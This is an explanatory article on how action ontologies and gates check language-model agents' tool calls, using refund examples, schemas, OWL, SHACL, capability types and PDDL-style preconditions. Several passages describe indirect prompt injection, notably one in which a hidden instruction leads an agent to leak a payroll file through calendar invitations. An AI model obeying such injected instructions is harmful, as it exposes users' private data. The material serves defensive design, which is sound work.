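# Action ontologies for checking the tool calls of language-model agents

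## What an action ontology is and how it checks a tool call

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software, such as an email account, a database or a payment system. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. Ordinary code then runs the function. An action ontology is a formal description of the kinds of action the agent can take. For each one, it lists the parameters, the conditions that must hold before the action may run, the changes the action makes, and the kinds of thing it acts on. A program called a gate, which stands between the model and the tools, can check each call against the ontology and refuse faulty ones.

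Describing actions by their conditions and results is much older than language models. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson did it in 1971 for STRIPS, a planning program at SRI International, and in 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues developed PDDL as a standard notation for planning researchers. A planner searches such descriptions for a series of actions that reaches a goal, whereas a gate only checks whether the action the model has already picked may run now.

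### From text to action

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange between an application and a model into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which contains a tool's name, an identifier for the call, and arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. The application runs the matching code, then sends the output back to the model. Finally, the model writes its answer or requests another tool. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns a call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location, and the application's code fetches the temperature. The application doesn't have to run the code as soon as it receives the call, and the gate checks the call before the code runs.

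Each tool comes with a schema, which describes the form its arguments must take and is usually written in JSON Schema. The schema for the weather tool requires text for the location and either "celsius" or "fahrenheit" for the units, and allows no other fields. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls follow the schema. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard through which servers offer tools to language models. Its *Tools* (2026) requires every tool to have an input schema and servers to validate all inputs.

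A schema can check more than the type of each field. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a bank-transfer tool whose schema contains an if-then rule that requires a compliance approval code when the amount exceeds 10,000. The validator can apply this rule because both the amount and the code are in the call. It cannot check whether the account holds enough money, because the balance is in the bank's ledger and changes from hour to hour. A schema of this kind compares a call with fixed rules about form. An action ontology adds a description of what the arguments refer to and the current state of those things.

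### The parts of an action ontology

*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) defines an ontology as a formal, machine-readable description of a domain and follows the usual division into two parts. The TBox holds general rules about classes and relations. For a shop, these might be that every order is placed by a customer and that nothing is both a customer and an order. The ABox holds facts about particular things, for instance that number 5512 is an order and that customer 318 placed it.

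The TBox changes less often than the ABox. SecureGARD, a gate for tool-using agents (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), freezes the TBox before deployment and lets only the ABox change while the agent works. A rule about refunds therefore stays the same from one customer to the next, while the shop's record of refunds changes with each payment. People usually write the TBox, sometimes with a language model proposing additions.

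An action type is a kind of action, as distinct from the tool that carries it out. Palantir's *Action types*, part of the documentation for the company's Foundry data platform, gives the example of "Assign Employee", which changes an employee's role, links the employee to a new manager and notifies both the old and new managers. Several tools can carry out one action type. A shop might issue refunds through a payment company's interface and through a form in its own order system. If both count as `issue_refund`, the shop can write its refund rules once. Xiong and colleagues give this as a main reason for using an ontology, because rules tied to one tool's interface do not carry over to another tool that does the same thing.

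A typed parameter is an argument that must belong to a stated class, such as Order or Money. Tool schemas often don't state the class. For example, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* reproduces an order-placing tool's schema in which the customer's number and the item's number are both plain strings.

 

That 2026 paper's example schema would accept a call with the two numbers swapped, because it only requires each to be a string. Typed parameters would require a Customer for one and an Item for the other.

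A precondition is a condition that must hold in the current state before an action may run. In an example from Palantir's *Submission criteria*, an airline lets staff change the aircraft on a flight only if they belong to the flight controllers' group and the aircraft is in operation at the time. The same person's request could succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday if the aircraft went out of service in between.

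An effect is a change that an action makes to the state when it succeeds. When "Assign Employee" succeeds, for example, the employee gains a new role and loses the old one. Xiong and colleagues connect actions to states through four relations. An action can *require* a state beforehand, *establish* or *invalidate* one by succeeding, or *observe* one, as a contact lookup does when it returns someone's address. A tool's contract consists of the preconditions and effects recorded for it.

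### The gate, step by step

Suppose that customer 318 paid $100 by card for order 5512, and that the shop has already refunded $70. The shop's agent has a tool named `create_refund`, which carries out the action type `issue_refund`. Its contract might look like this:

```
issue_refund(order: Order, amount: Money above zero, method: PaymentMethod)
  requires  the customer who placed the order is verified
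  requires  amount ≤ paid(order) − refunded(order)
  requires  method = the method that paid for the order
  effect    refunded(order) increases by amount
```

The example is close to commercial practice. Stripe's *Create a refund*, the payment company's documentation for developers, allows several partial refunds of one charge, up to the amount that remains, and sends the money back to the card originally charged. Stripe counts in the smallest unit of the currency, so $30 is 3000 cents. If the shop's tool does the same, a request for a $30 refund reads:

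```
{"name": "create_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "5512", "amount": 3000, "method_id": "card-9"}}
```

First, the gate parses the text of the call into a name and a set of arguments. If a bracket is missing, parsing can fail and the check ends. Second, the gate looks for `create_refund` on the list of tools this agent may use, which catches any name the model has made up. Third, it checks the arguments against the schema, which requires strings for the order and the payment method and a whole number above zero for the amount. These first three steps use only the call, the list of tools and the schema.

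In the fourth step, grounding, the gate maps the call to an action type and its arguments to known things. Here `create_refund` becomes `issue_refund`, the string "5512" becomes a particular order, and 3000 becomes thirty dollars. Xiong and colleagues write the call as a pair (*u*, *θ*), the tool and its arguments. Grounding turns this pair into a record of the action's class, its effects, the roles of its parameters, and its context, which includes where each argument came from.

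Every later check depends on this mapping. If the tool counted in cents but the gate read 3000 as dollars, the gate would block a legitimate thirty-dollar refund, which is a false refusal. If the tool counted in dollars but the gate read 3000 as cents, the gate would approve thirty dollars and the tool would pay out three thousand, which is a more expensive mistake.

Fifth, the gate checks the parameter types. Number 5512 must be an Order, the sum must be a positive amount of Money, and card 9 must be a PaymentMethod.

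The sixth step is to look up the facts that the preconditions mention: who placed the order, whether that person has proved their identity, how much they paid and how, and how much the shop has refunded. These facts would come from the shop's order database and whatever service checks identities. They should not come from the model, because it could then approve its own request by stating in its call that the customer is verified. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) prevents this for agents that work from screenshots and documents by using a gate that accepts only certificates from separate verifiers as evidence, not the model's free text. SecureGARD similarly prevents the model's claims and loose text in emails from adding facts to the ABox.

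Knowing an order's number also doesn't prove that a caller has the right to act on it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance states that an identifier a server hands out for later calls "is a name, not a capability", and that a server with authenticated users should check the caller's authorisation every time. In the refund contract, the condition on the customer provides this check, so a stranger can't obtain a refund by quoting order 5512, even though the order is real.

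The seventh step tests the preconditions. In Xiong and colleagues' notation, the gate computes the missing requirements

*M* = Req(*x*) \ State(*A*),

where Req(*x*) is the set of states that action *x* requires, State(*A*) is the set of states verified in the ABox, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. For the $30 refund, the customer is verified, the card is the original one, and 30 ≤ 100 − 70. Nothing is missing, so *M* is empty.

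The eighth step is the verdict. SecureGARD has three possible outcomes, while a simple gate only allows or refuses. An action is *forbidden* if it exceeds limits based on the user's request, the tool's capabilities and the origin of the arguments. An action within those limits is *waiting* if *M* contains anything and *ready* if *M* is empty. If customer 318 had not yet had an identity check, the refund would wait while the agent arranged one, and the gate would then check the refund again. Zhang and colleagues use *allow*, *ask* and *block*, with *ask* only for cases where the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible.

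The tool runs only at the ninth step, and it may still fail. Stripe returns an error if a refund exceeds what is left on the charge, even if an earlier check approved it. Caldeira likewise gives the bank's own rules final authority after the schema check. These second checks are useful because the gate's facts may be out of date by the time the tool runs. The gate is still needed because a payment company has no reason to know the shop's rule about verified customers.

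Last, the gate records the effects. SecureGARD does this only after the tool has succeeded:

new facts = (old facts − facts the action invalidates) ∪ facts it establishes ∪ facts verified in the tool's output

In the example, the record changes from "refunded $70" to "refunded $100". If the model sends the same call again, the gate rejects it because nothing remains to refund. A gate that skipped this update would approve the duplicate and leave the payment company to catch it.

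### Four refund requests

Four variations on the call fail in different ways. In all four, the shop has already refunded $70 of the $100, the customer is verified, and the call names the original card.

| Order given | Amount given | What the customer wants | Result | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5512 | "forty" | a refund | fails the schema check | malformed |
| 318 | 3000 ($30) | a refund | fails the type check | ill-typed |
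| 5512 | 4000 ($40) | a refund | fails a precondition | inadmissible |
| 5512 | 3000 ($30) | an exchange | passes every check | unwanted |

The word "forty" is text where the schema requires a whole number. The gate can reject this malformed request without any information about the shop, and the model can often repair it from the error message. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, which applications should pass back to the model so that it can try again. A proposed change to the protocol classed all argument validation failures as tool execution errors. *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, instead treats malformed arguments as protocol errors, which it raises before execution without recording a tool event. It records a well-formed call that breaks a consent or authorisation rule as a failed event. Anyone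 counting bad requests from logs needs to know which convention the system follows.

The gate stops at the first fault, so a malformed call can hide other problems. A request to refund "forty" on order 318 fails the schema check, and the gate finds the wrong order number only after the model has corrected the amount. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles this in its evaluation method by assigning each failed call a single cause, chosen in a fixed order with the schema first and preconditions later.

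The second request gives the customer's number instead of the order's. The schema check passes because "318" is a string of the right form. The gate then finds that 318 is a Customer. The TBox has a rule that no Customer is an Order, so the request is ill-typed.

This works only if the shop never gives a customer and an order the same number. If someone else's order were also numbered 318, the gate could ground the string to that order and find nothing wrong with its class. The type check would then miss the mistake, though the precondition on the customer might still stop the refund. Zhou and colleagues avoid such collisions by giving each thing a unique identifier. Stripe's identifiers begin with a few letters that differ by kind, such as `ch_` for a charge and `re_` for a refund, so even a schema could catch some swaps by checking the prefix. If the application already has the order number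 from an earlier step, OpenAI recommends removing that parameter and letting code supply the value, so that the model can't get it wrong.

The $40 request is well formed and correctly typed, but the state of the order makes it inadmissible. The shop has already refunded $70, which leaves only $30 to refund. The same call would have been acceptable before that refund.

Waiting would not help here, because the gate already has the figures that rule out $40. A call can wait for an identity check that has not happened yet, since that check may still succeed. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is about to email a payroll file to an address that an attacker's message describes as verified. The call waits at first because nothing has confirmed the address. A contact lookup then returns a different address for the intended recipient, so the gate forbids the call.

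The designer decides how much explanation the gate returns. Palantir lets builders attach a message to a condition so that people can see why the system blocked an action. A message that only $30 remains refundable would also help an agent, but it could prompt the agent to resend the call for $30 whether or not the customer wants that. Caldeira advises developers to distinguish invalid arguments, which an agent may repair and retry, from business-rule refusals, after which it should stop.

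In the last case, the customer had asked to exchange the goods for another size. The call is identical to the one that passed all ten steps above, so the gate allows it too. The money goes out and the customer still has no exchange. The call would be the same whether the model had misread the message, settled on $30 after the gate refused $40, or followed an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction meant to redirect an agent's actions and hidden in material the agent reads.

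*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) uses a similar division with three classes. "Interface misuse" corresponds to malformed requests, "execution failures" to calls that fit the schema but fail a condition at run time, and "semantic misuse" to calls that fit the schema but do not serve the task. The paper has no separate class for ill-typed requests. A customer number in the order field would fit the schema if both were strings, and would probably surface as an execution failure when the tool found no such order. A separate class is useful because preventing ill-typed requests takes better types and identifiers rather than fresher facts about the order.

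A shop could try to catch the unwanted refund by adding a precondition that the customer has requested a refund on this order. SecureGARD has a general rule of this sort, which forbids any state-changing action unless it follows from the user's original goal or from an approved revision of the plan. Such a rule makes the fourth request inadmissible if the ABox correctly records what the customer wants. That is easy to record when the customer has pressed an "exchange" button on a returns page, but a rambling message has to be interpreted. If a language model misreads the message, its mistake can enter the ABox as a fact, and the gate will enforce it.

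## What type checks can guarantee

A type is a set of allowed values, and a type check tests whether an argument belongs to that set. Any argument that passes is therefore an allowed value, even in a call that nobody thought to test. Narrower types exclude more bad calls but take more information to check. For example, a program needs only the call to recognise a string, but it also needs a shop's records to recognise an Order.

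### JSON Schema

A schema for the shop's refund tool might look like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "order_id":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]+$"},
   "amount":    {"type": "integer", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
   "method_id": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["order_id", "amount", "method_id"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A type check can reject a call that has no amount, an amount of "forty", an order number containing letters, or an extra field. It cannot establish whether the number 5512 identifies an order, a customer or nothing.

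JSON Schema can compare a value with a constant, as `exclusiveMinimum` does, but it has no keyword for comparing one field with another. A hotel-booking schema can therefore require two well-formed dates, but it can't require the check-out date to be later than the check-in date.

Developers can extend what a schema checks by writing current facts into it. If customer 318 has three orders, the application can generate a schema that accepts only those three order numbers, so a call that names any other order fails. This works while the list is short and up to date. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, gives a limit of 1,000 listed values per schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a delay the first time an application uses a schema, so a new list for each customer would slow the agent down.

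### Constrained decoding

A gate can apply a schema after the model has written a call. Constrained decoding applies it while the model is still writing, so that a call of the wrong form never appears. It relies on the fact that a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general loop, which for a tool schema runs as follows:

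1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that define the well-formed outputs.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next place in the text.
3. A program called a completion engine tests each token. If the text so far plus that token could still grow into a well-formed output, the token gets a 1, and otherwise a 0. This list of ones and zeros is the mask.
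4. The sampling program sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero and draws the next token from the rest.
5. The program adds that token to the text and returns to step 2, until the output is complete.

If *z*(*t*) is the model's score for token *t* and *m*(*t*) is its entry in the mask, the probability of drawing *t* is

*P*(*t*) = *m*(*t*) · exp *z*(*t*) / Σ *m*(*j*) · exp *z*(*j*),

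where the sum runs over every token *j* in the vocabulary.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a simple JSON grammar in which only two tokens can follow an opening brace: a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which ends an empty object. The refund schema has required fields, so it also rules out the closing brace.

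Suppose the model has reached the amount and is most likely to write "forty". It gives the opening quotation mark a probability of 90%, the digit 4 a probability of 6%, and the digit 3 a probability of 3%, with other illegal tokens sharing the last 1%. The mask removes everything except the two digits, whose probabilities rise to two thirds and one third. If the model then writes 40, the result is a well-formed request to refund forty cents, which is a hundredth of the correct amount.

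*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that if the engine is exact, every completed output fits the grammar by construction, but the model might never finish, and the output might not mean the right thing. Enforcing a grammar now slows the model only slightly. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) computed masks for JSON schemas up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, and the model ran almost as fast overall as it did without constraints.

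A badly chosen grammar can also rule out the correct answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar that requires one of ten tool names removes the option of calling no tool. The agent would then have to call one even when it should ask the customer a question. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite problem. Some models mark their tool calls with special tags, and if the application requires all output to follow a JSON schema, the mask blocks those tags and the model can't call a tool at all.

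### What the main providers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer modes in which they promise well-formed tool calls, though the defaults and exceptions differ. In OpenAI's strict mode, the schema must mark every field as required and forbid undeclared fields. A developer can make a field optional in practice by allowing the value null. If the developer omits the strict setting, OpenAI's Responses interface tries to convert the schema to strict form and falls back to "best effort" if it can't. The older Chat Completions interface uses best effort by default, so two applications with the same schema can have different guarantees.

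Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that a strict tool's arguments follow its schema and that the tool's name is always valid. It says developers need not validate and retry calls. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs lists exceptions. A safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a reply that reaches its length limit may be incomplete. The model may also change the capitalisation of a listed value, so Anthropic advises developers to avoid values that differ only in capitalisation. One request can include at most 20 strict tools.

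Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* says that the VALIDATED and ANY modes ensure that calls fit the schema. ANY also forces the model to call a function every time. Google does not make the same guarantee about the schema for AUTO, the default mode when an application supplies only its own functions.

A gate should therefore keep its own schema check. This takes almost no compute and catches both the listed exceptions and calls from models whose developers never turned on strict mode. None of the three companies promises that the values are right. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fill a schema when the user's input is unrelated to the schema.

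### Named classes and the OWL trap

A named class such as Order can exclude a customer's number that a schema would accept. Two languages from W3C, the web's main standards body, can express the rule that a refund's order must be an Order, but they differ greatly in how they handle a violation. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is for reasoning, in which a program called a reasoner draws conclusions from rules and facts. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is for validation, in which a program compares data with a description called a shape and reports every mismatch. Both work on facts written as triples, each with a subject, a property and a value.

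The following triples describe a refund call that wrongly gives customer 318 as the order. The word `a` means "is a".

```
:order        rdfs:range  :Order .         # rule
:call7        :order      :customer318 .   # from the call
:customer318  a           :Customer .      # from the shop's records
```

In OWL, the first line means "anything that appears as the value of `order` is an Order". A programmer would probably read it as "the value of `order` must be an Order", but a reasoner instead infers that customer 318 is an Order. It reports no error because nothing in the triples prevents a customer from also being an order.

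The contradiction appears only after someone adds the rule that Customer and Order are disjoint, meaning that they share no members. The reasoner then finds that customer 318 belongs to both classes and reports that the ontology is inconsistent. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the ontology is useless for reasoning until someone removes the bad fact. A gate that works this way should therefore test each call on a temporary copy of the ontology.

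Disjointness does not help detect a made-up order number. If the model issues a refund call for order 9999 and the shop has no record of that number, the reasoner infers that 9999 is an Order, and no other fact contradicts it.

This behaviour follows from OWL's open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown, not false. If a rule requires every order to have a customer and the data lists none, the reasoner infers that the order has a customer the data doesn't name. OWL also allows two names to refer to one thing. If each order can have only one customer and the data lists two, the reasoner infers that they are the same person, unless another statement declares them different. These inferences are sensible when combining incomplete data from many websites, but a gate must check what the shop has recorded.

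SHACL makes the closed-world assumption, as Bonino (2022), in *Shapes Constraint Language*, a set of lecture slides, notes. Under it, a fact that is absent from the data counts as false. A shape for the refund could be:

```
:RefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :IssueRefund ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :order  ; sh:class :Order ;
                sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :amount ; sh:minExclusive 0 ;
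                sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] .
```

Customer 318 and 9999 both fail this check because no triple types either one as an Order. The shape needs no statement about disjoint classes. In a similar example from the W3C specification, a shape requires employers to be companies, and a person named Calvin works for `UntypedCompany`, which has no declared type. The validator reports a violation that identifies Calvin, the property, the offending value and the type of constraint. Given the equivalent range rule, an OWL reasoner would instead infer that `UntypedCompany` is a company.

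The closed-world assumption can cause false refusals. If a customer placed an order a minute ago and the ABox doesn't yet include it, the gate will block a legitimate refund.

Combining the two languages can reintroduce this problem. W3C allows SHACL validators to check data after a reasoner has added its conclusions. If the reasoner applied the range rule, customer 318 has the type Order and passes the shape's class check. Developers who use both languages can avoid this by validating first or by restricting the reasoner to safer inferences, such as those from subclasses.

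### One rule for many tools

Classes can inherit rules from broader classes. Suppose a company wants agents to send data only to approved recipients. Its ontology could define a class of actions called `SendDataOutside` and place three others beneath it:

```
:SendEmail    rdfs:subClassOf  :SendDataOutside .
:UploadFile   rdfs:subClassOf  :SendDataOutside .
:PostMessage  rdfs:subClassOf  :SendDataOutside .
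```

The company then writes one shape that targets `SendDataOutside` and requires the recipient to be an `ApprovedRecipient`. In W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft of the language's next version, a shape that targets a class also applies to the members of all its direct and indirect subclasses. The rule therefore covers email, upload and chat tools. If the company later adds a fax tool, it can extend the rule to that tool by adding one more subclass line.

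The subclass lines have to be somewhere the validator reads them. Under the 2017 version of SHACL, the validator reads them from the data it is checking. According to the 2026 draft, some validators can also read them from the file of shapes. If the company keeps its class hierarchy in a separate TBox file and validates only the ABox, the validator can't identify sending an email as a way of sending data outside, so it will skip the rule and report no violation.

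A SHACL validator also reports that the data conforms when a call has no class, because no shape targets the call and nothing is checked. The gate can prevent this by refusing any call without a known action type, or by validating the call directly against the right shape, since SHACL ignores targets in that case.

Neither measure helps when the gate assigns the wrong class. Suppose a tool named `create_event` adds meetings to a calendar, and the ontology's author has grounded it to `EditCalendar`, which is not a kind of `SendDataOutside`. But the calendar service also emails each guest an invitation that includes the event's description. An attacker's hidden instruction tells the agent to create a meeting, paste the payroll into the description and invite an outside address. The gate allows the call because every argument has the right type and the call satisfies every rule for editing calendars.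 It never applies the rule on sending data, so the service emails the payroll to the outside address.

The author could fix this by giving the call a second class, `SendDataOutside`, whenever the guest list includes an outside address. The correct class then depends on the arguments as well as the tool. The same is true of a chat tool if only some of its channels include people from partner companies. Inheritance saves work because a call gets many rules from one class, but a wrong class can therefore remove many rules at once.

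### The cost of reasoning

A gate that uses OWL must also allow for the time the reasoner takes. Checking consistency in OWL 2 DL, the full version of the language for which reasoning is still decidable, is complete for the complexity class N2EXPTIME, whose worst-case time limits grow roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an ontology of size *n*. That is about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Practical reasoners are often quick on real ontologies, but the worst case makes it hard to guarantee a waiting customer a quick answer.

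The OWL 2 standard therefore defines three lighter profiles, in which checking consistency takes at most polynomial time. Each gives up some expressive power:

| Profile | Suited to | Example of what it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| EL | very large class hierarchies, such as medical vocabularies | that a thing belongs to one class or another |
| QL | large databases, which it queries in their own language | that a relation is transitive, as "part of" is |
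| RL | rule engines | that some unnamed thing must exist |

All three can express subclasses, ranges and disjoint classes, so the refund and data-sending examples don't need a more expressive language. SHACL avoids most of the computation that full inference requires, because it only has to follow subclass links.

### Units, currencies and value limits

The number 3000 is well-formed whatever its unit. Counted in a currency's smallest unit, it is thirty dollars or three thousand yen, because the yen has no subunit in use. A Money type that stores a currency and unit with the number lets the gate reject a yen amount where the tool takes dollars, and prevents the gate from comparing the two as plain numbers. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program produced thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds. A unit check would have stopped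 the second program from accepting them.

Checking units doesn't catch a wrong number with a valid label. If the amount should be thirty dollars but the model writes 30 and labels it as US cents, the type check passes.

A value restriction narrows a type further by limiting its range. Requiring a refund to be above zero excludes a refund of minus $30, which badly written code might turn into a charge. A fixed ceiling of $500 would exclude the largest mistaken refunds, regardless of the order's state. A fixed range cannot be relied on to exclude a $40 refund on an order with $30 left to refund, because the amount left changes with each payment.

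Whether constrained decoding can enforce such a range depends on the provider. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic returns an error if the schema contains numerical limits. If a developer deletes the limit to get the schema accepted, the remaining type, "integer", allows −3000. For small ranges, the developer can list the allowed values, as Anthropic does for one to ten passengers in a flight-search example. Amounts in cents would need too long a list, so the gate has to check the sign.

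SHACL can limit values too, and it can also compare two properties of the same thing. Bonino lists a constraint that requires one value to be less than or equal to another. With it, a shape could require that an order's refunds not exceed its payments.

### Types that track capabilities

All the types so far describe the arguments of a single call, so they don't prevent an agent from reading a secret file in one well-typed call and emailing its contents in another. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a type system that records what each piece of code can do. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of making separate tool calls, and a compiler checks each program before it runs.

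A capability here is a value in the program that grants access to a resource, such as a file or a network connection. Code without the capability can't use the resource. A function's type lists the capabilities it retains. For example, a function that writes text to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces show that it uses `f`. A function whose type lists no capabilities is pure, which means it can compute a result but can't write, send or change anything.

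Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can transform the contents through a method named `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

```
secret.map(text => text.length)                  // accepted
secret.map(text => { f.write(text); text })      // rejected: uses f
```

The result of `map` stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. To summarize a secret document, the agent can pass it to a trusted local model, whose answer is also wrapped.

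The compiler also limits how long access lasts. A program can request access to the files in one folder for the length of a block of code. If the block tries to return a function that still holds the file access, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type would mention a capability that no longer exists outside the block. Agents must write in a "safe mode" that excludes language features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type conversions. Some checks still happen at run time, including the one that stops a program from opening a path outside its folder.

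The resulting guarantee covers any program that would move wrapped data to a file, a website or the agent's own conversation without permission, whether the model was mistaken, malicious or following an injected instruction. It holds only if the compiler, the capability library, the runtime and the trusted local model all work correctly.

Odersky and colleagues tested the system on a software project with secrets in one directory. Each of two models faced 120 combinations of a user task and an injected instruction, and 11 requests in which the user tried to extract the secrets directly. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections but leaked in 2 of the 11 direct requests, while MiniMax M2.5 leaked in 3 of the injection cases and 8 of the direct requests. The perfect scores mainly show that the implementation works, since the compiler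 is designed to make such leaks impossible. For Claude, the measured benefit comes from only two requests. The researchers also adapted the four standard domains of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, to their system, and it blocked every injection except one.

Agents performed about as well writing typed programs as making ordinary tool calls. On simulated airline and retail customer service, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks with typed programs. On a set of software repairs, the one model tested solved 41.7%, down from 43.3% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of the customer-service programs, and the models had to try again. The reusable part of the system takes about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and retail domains each needed a few hundred more.

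Type checks leave several kinds of harm possible. A program's running time could reveal a little about a secret. The compiler can't control an outside command that the agent is allowed to start, so the researchers recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox, which isolates running programs from the rest of the computer. The types also don't ensure that a permitted action is the right one, so an agent with the capability to issue refunds could still refund a customer who wanted an exchange.

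## What precondition checks can guarantee

Precondition checks can test conditions that types can't express, such as whether a refund exceeds the amount left on an order. If every action type has the right preconditions, the gate can also guarantee that a rule stays true over any number of calls while checking only one call at a time.

### Hoare's triples

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation that programmers now usually write as {*P*} *Q* {*R*}. It means that if condition *P* is true before program *Q* runs, *R* will be true when *Q* finishes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) recounts how Bertrand Meyer later brought the idea into everyday software development under the name "contract".

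Hoare's axiom for assignments lets an author work backwards from the desired result to the precondition. Suppose the refund tool adds the amount to a running total, and the shop wants the total never to exceed what the customer paid. The author takes the desired result, "refunded ≤ paid", and replaces "refunded" with the expression that the program assigns to it:

{refunded + amount ≤ paid}  refunded := refunded + amount  {refunded ≤ paid}

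The condition on the left is the balance check from the refund contract, so the contract's author can calculate it instead of guessing. Any looser condition would allow a refund that breaks the rule. Under Hoare's rule of consequence, a stricter condition keeps the same result, so the shop can also require a verified customer.

The Hoare triple guarantees nothing if the program doesn't finish, so it doesn't cover a tool that pays the customer and then crashes before updating the total.

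### STRIPS and the frame problem

STRIPS applied preconditions and results to a robot that moves boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave each action a precondition, a delete list of facts that may stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. Their action for pushing object *k* from place *m* to place *n* is, in words:

```
push(k, m, n)
  precondition  the robot is at m, and k is at m
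  delete list   the robot is at m;  k is at m
  add list      the robot is at n;  k is at n
```

STRIPS computes the state after a push by removing the facts that the push makes false and adding the ones it makes true. SecureGARD updates its ABox in much the same way.

Neither list mentions the other boxes, which stay where they are. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Cordell Green's earlier problem solver needed an explicit axiom for each relation that an action left unchanged, such as one stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. With 50 actions and 200 relations, that could require nearly 10,000 axioms. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) named only the relations that an action changes and assumed that all others stay true.

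The convention saves a lot of writing, but whenever a contract omits an effect, the ABox becomes wrong. Suppose a full refund also cancels the delivery, but the contract doesn't mention this. The ABox still lists the order as ready to ship, so the gate may let the agent send goods for which the customer has already been refunded.

Facts derived from other facts can also go out of date. If two boxes stand side by side and the robot pushes one away, the stored fact that they are neighbours becomes false. Fikes and Nilsson therefore linked each derived fact to the basic facts it depends on. A shop can avoid the problem by storing only the amounts paid and refunded, and subtracting whenever it needs to know what is left.

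### The refund in PDDL

*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for that year's planning competition, kept the rule that facts an action doesn't mention persist. PDDL has typed parameters, and an action ends a fact by asserting its negation rather than through a delete list. The 1998 language already had a form of numeric variable, but nobody used it, according to *PDDL2.1*, a page from ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. Maria Fox and Derek Long added numbers again in PDDL2.1, the version for the 2002 competition.

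In a PDDL-like notation, the refund action reads:

```
(:action issue_refund
  :parameters   (?o - order  ?a - money  ?m - method)
  :vars         (?c - customer)
  :precondition (and (placed ?c ?o)
                     (verified ?c)
                     (paid_with ?o ?m)
                     (> ?a 0)
                     (<= (+ (refunded ?o) ?a) (paid ?o)))
  :effect       (increase (refunded ?o) ?a))
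```

The `:parameters` line lists the call's three arguments and their types. The `:vars` line introduces a customer whom the call does not name, so the gate must find that customer in the shop's records. The 1998 manual treats it as an error if more than one customer fits.

In the precondition, `placed` identifies the customer who made the order, and the next three conditions come from the earlier contract. PDDL puts each operator before its arguments, so the last condition means "refunded + amount ≤ paid", which is the condition from Hoare's axiom. The effect raises the refunded total and leaves everything else unchanged.

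Strict PDDL2.1 does not allow a number as an action parameter because a planner would then have to consider every possible value, whereas a gate only has to check the value in the proposed tool call.

PDDL also has conditional effects, which an author can easily confuse with preconditions. In one of the manual's examples, an action puts an object in a briefcase. If the object and the briefcase are in different places, the action is still legal but has no effect. If an author wrote the refund's balance check as a conditional effect, the gate would allow a $40 refund that failed the check and record no change, but the payment service would still send the $40.

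### Proving that a rule always holds

An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout a process. Let *I* be the invariant that the shop wants, and *P*ₐ the precondition of action type *a*. The gate preserves *I* if two things are true:

1. *I* is true at the start.
2. {*I* and *P*ₐ} *a* {*I*} is true for every action type *a*.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*ₙ the state after *n* admitted actions. *I* is true in *s*₀. Suppose that *I* is true in *s*ₙ and that the gate admits one more action, *a*. The gate admits *a* only if *P*ₐ is true in *s*ₙ, so both *I* and *P*ₐ are true before the action. By the triple, *I* is then true in *s*ₙ₊₁. Therefore *I* is true after any sequence of admitted actions.

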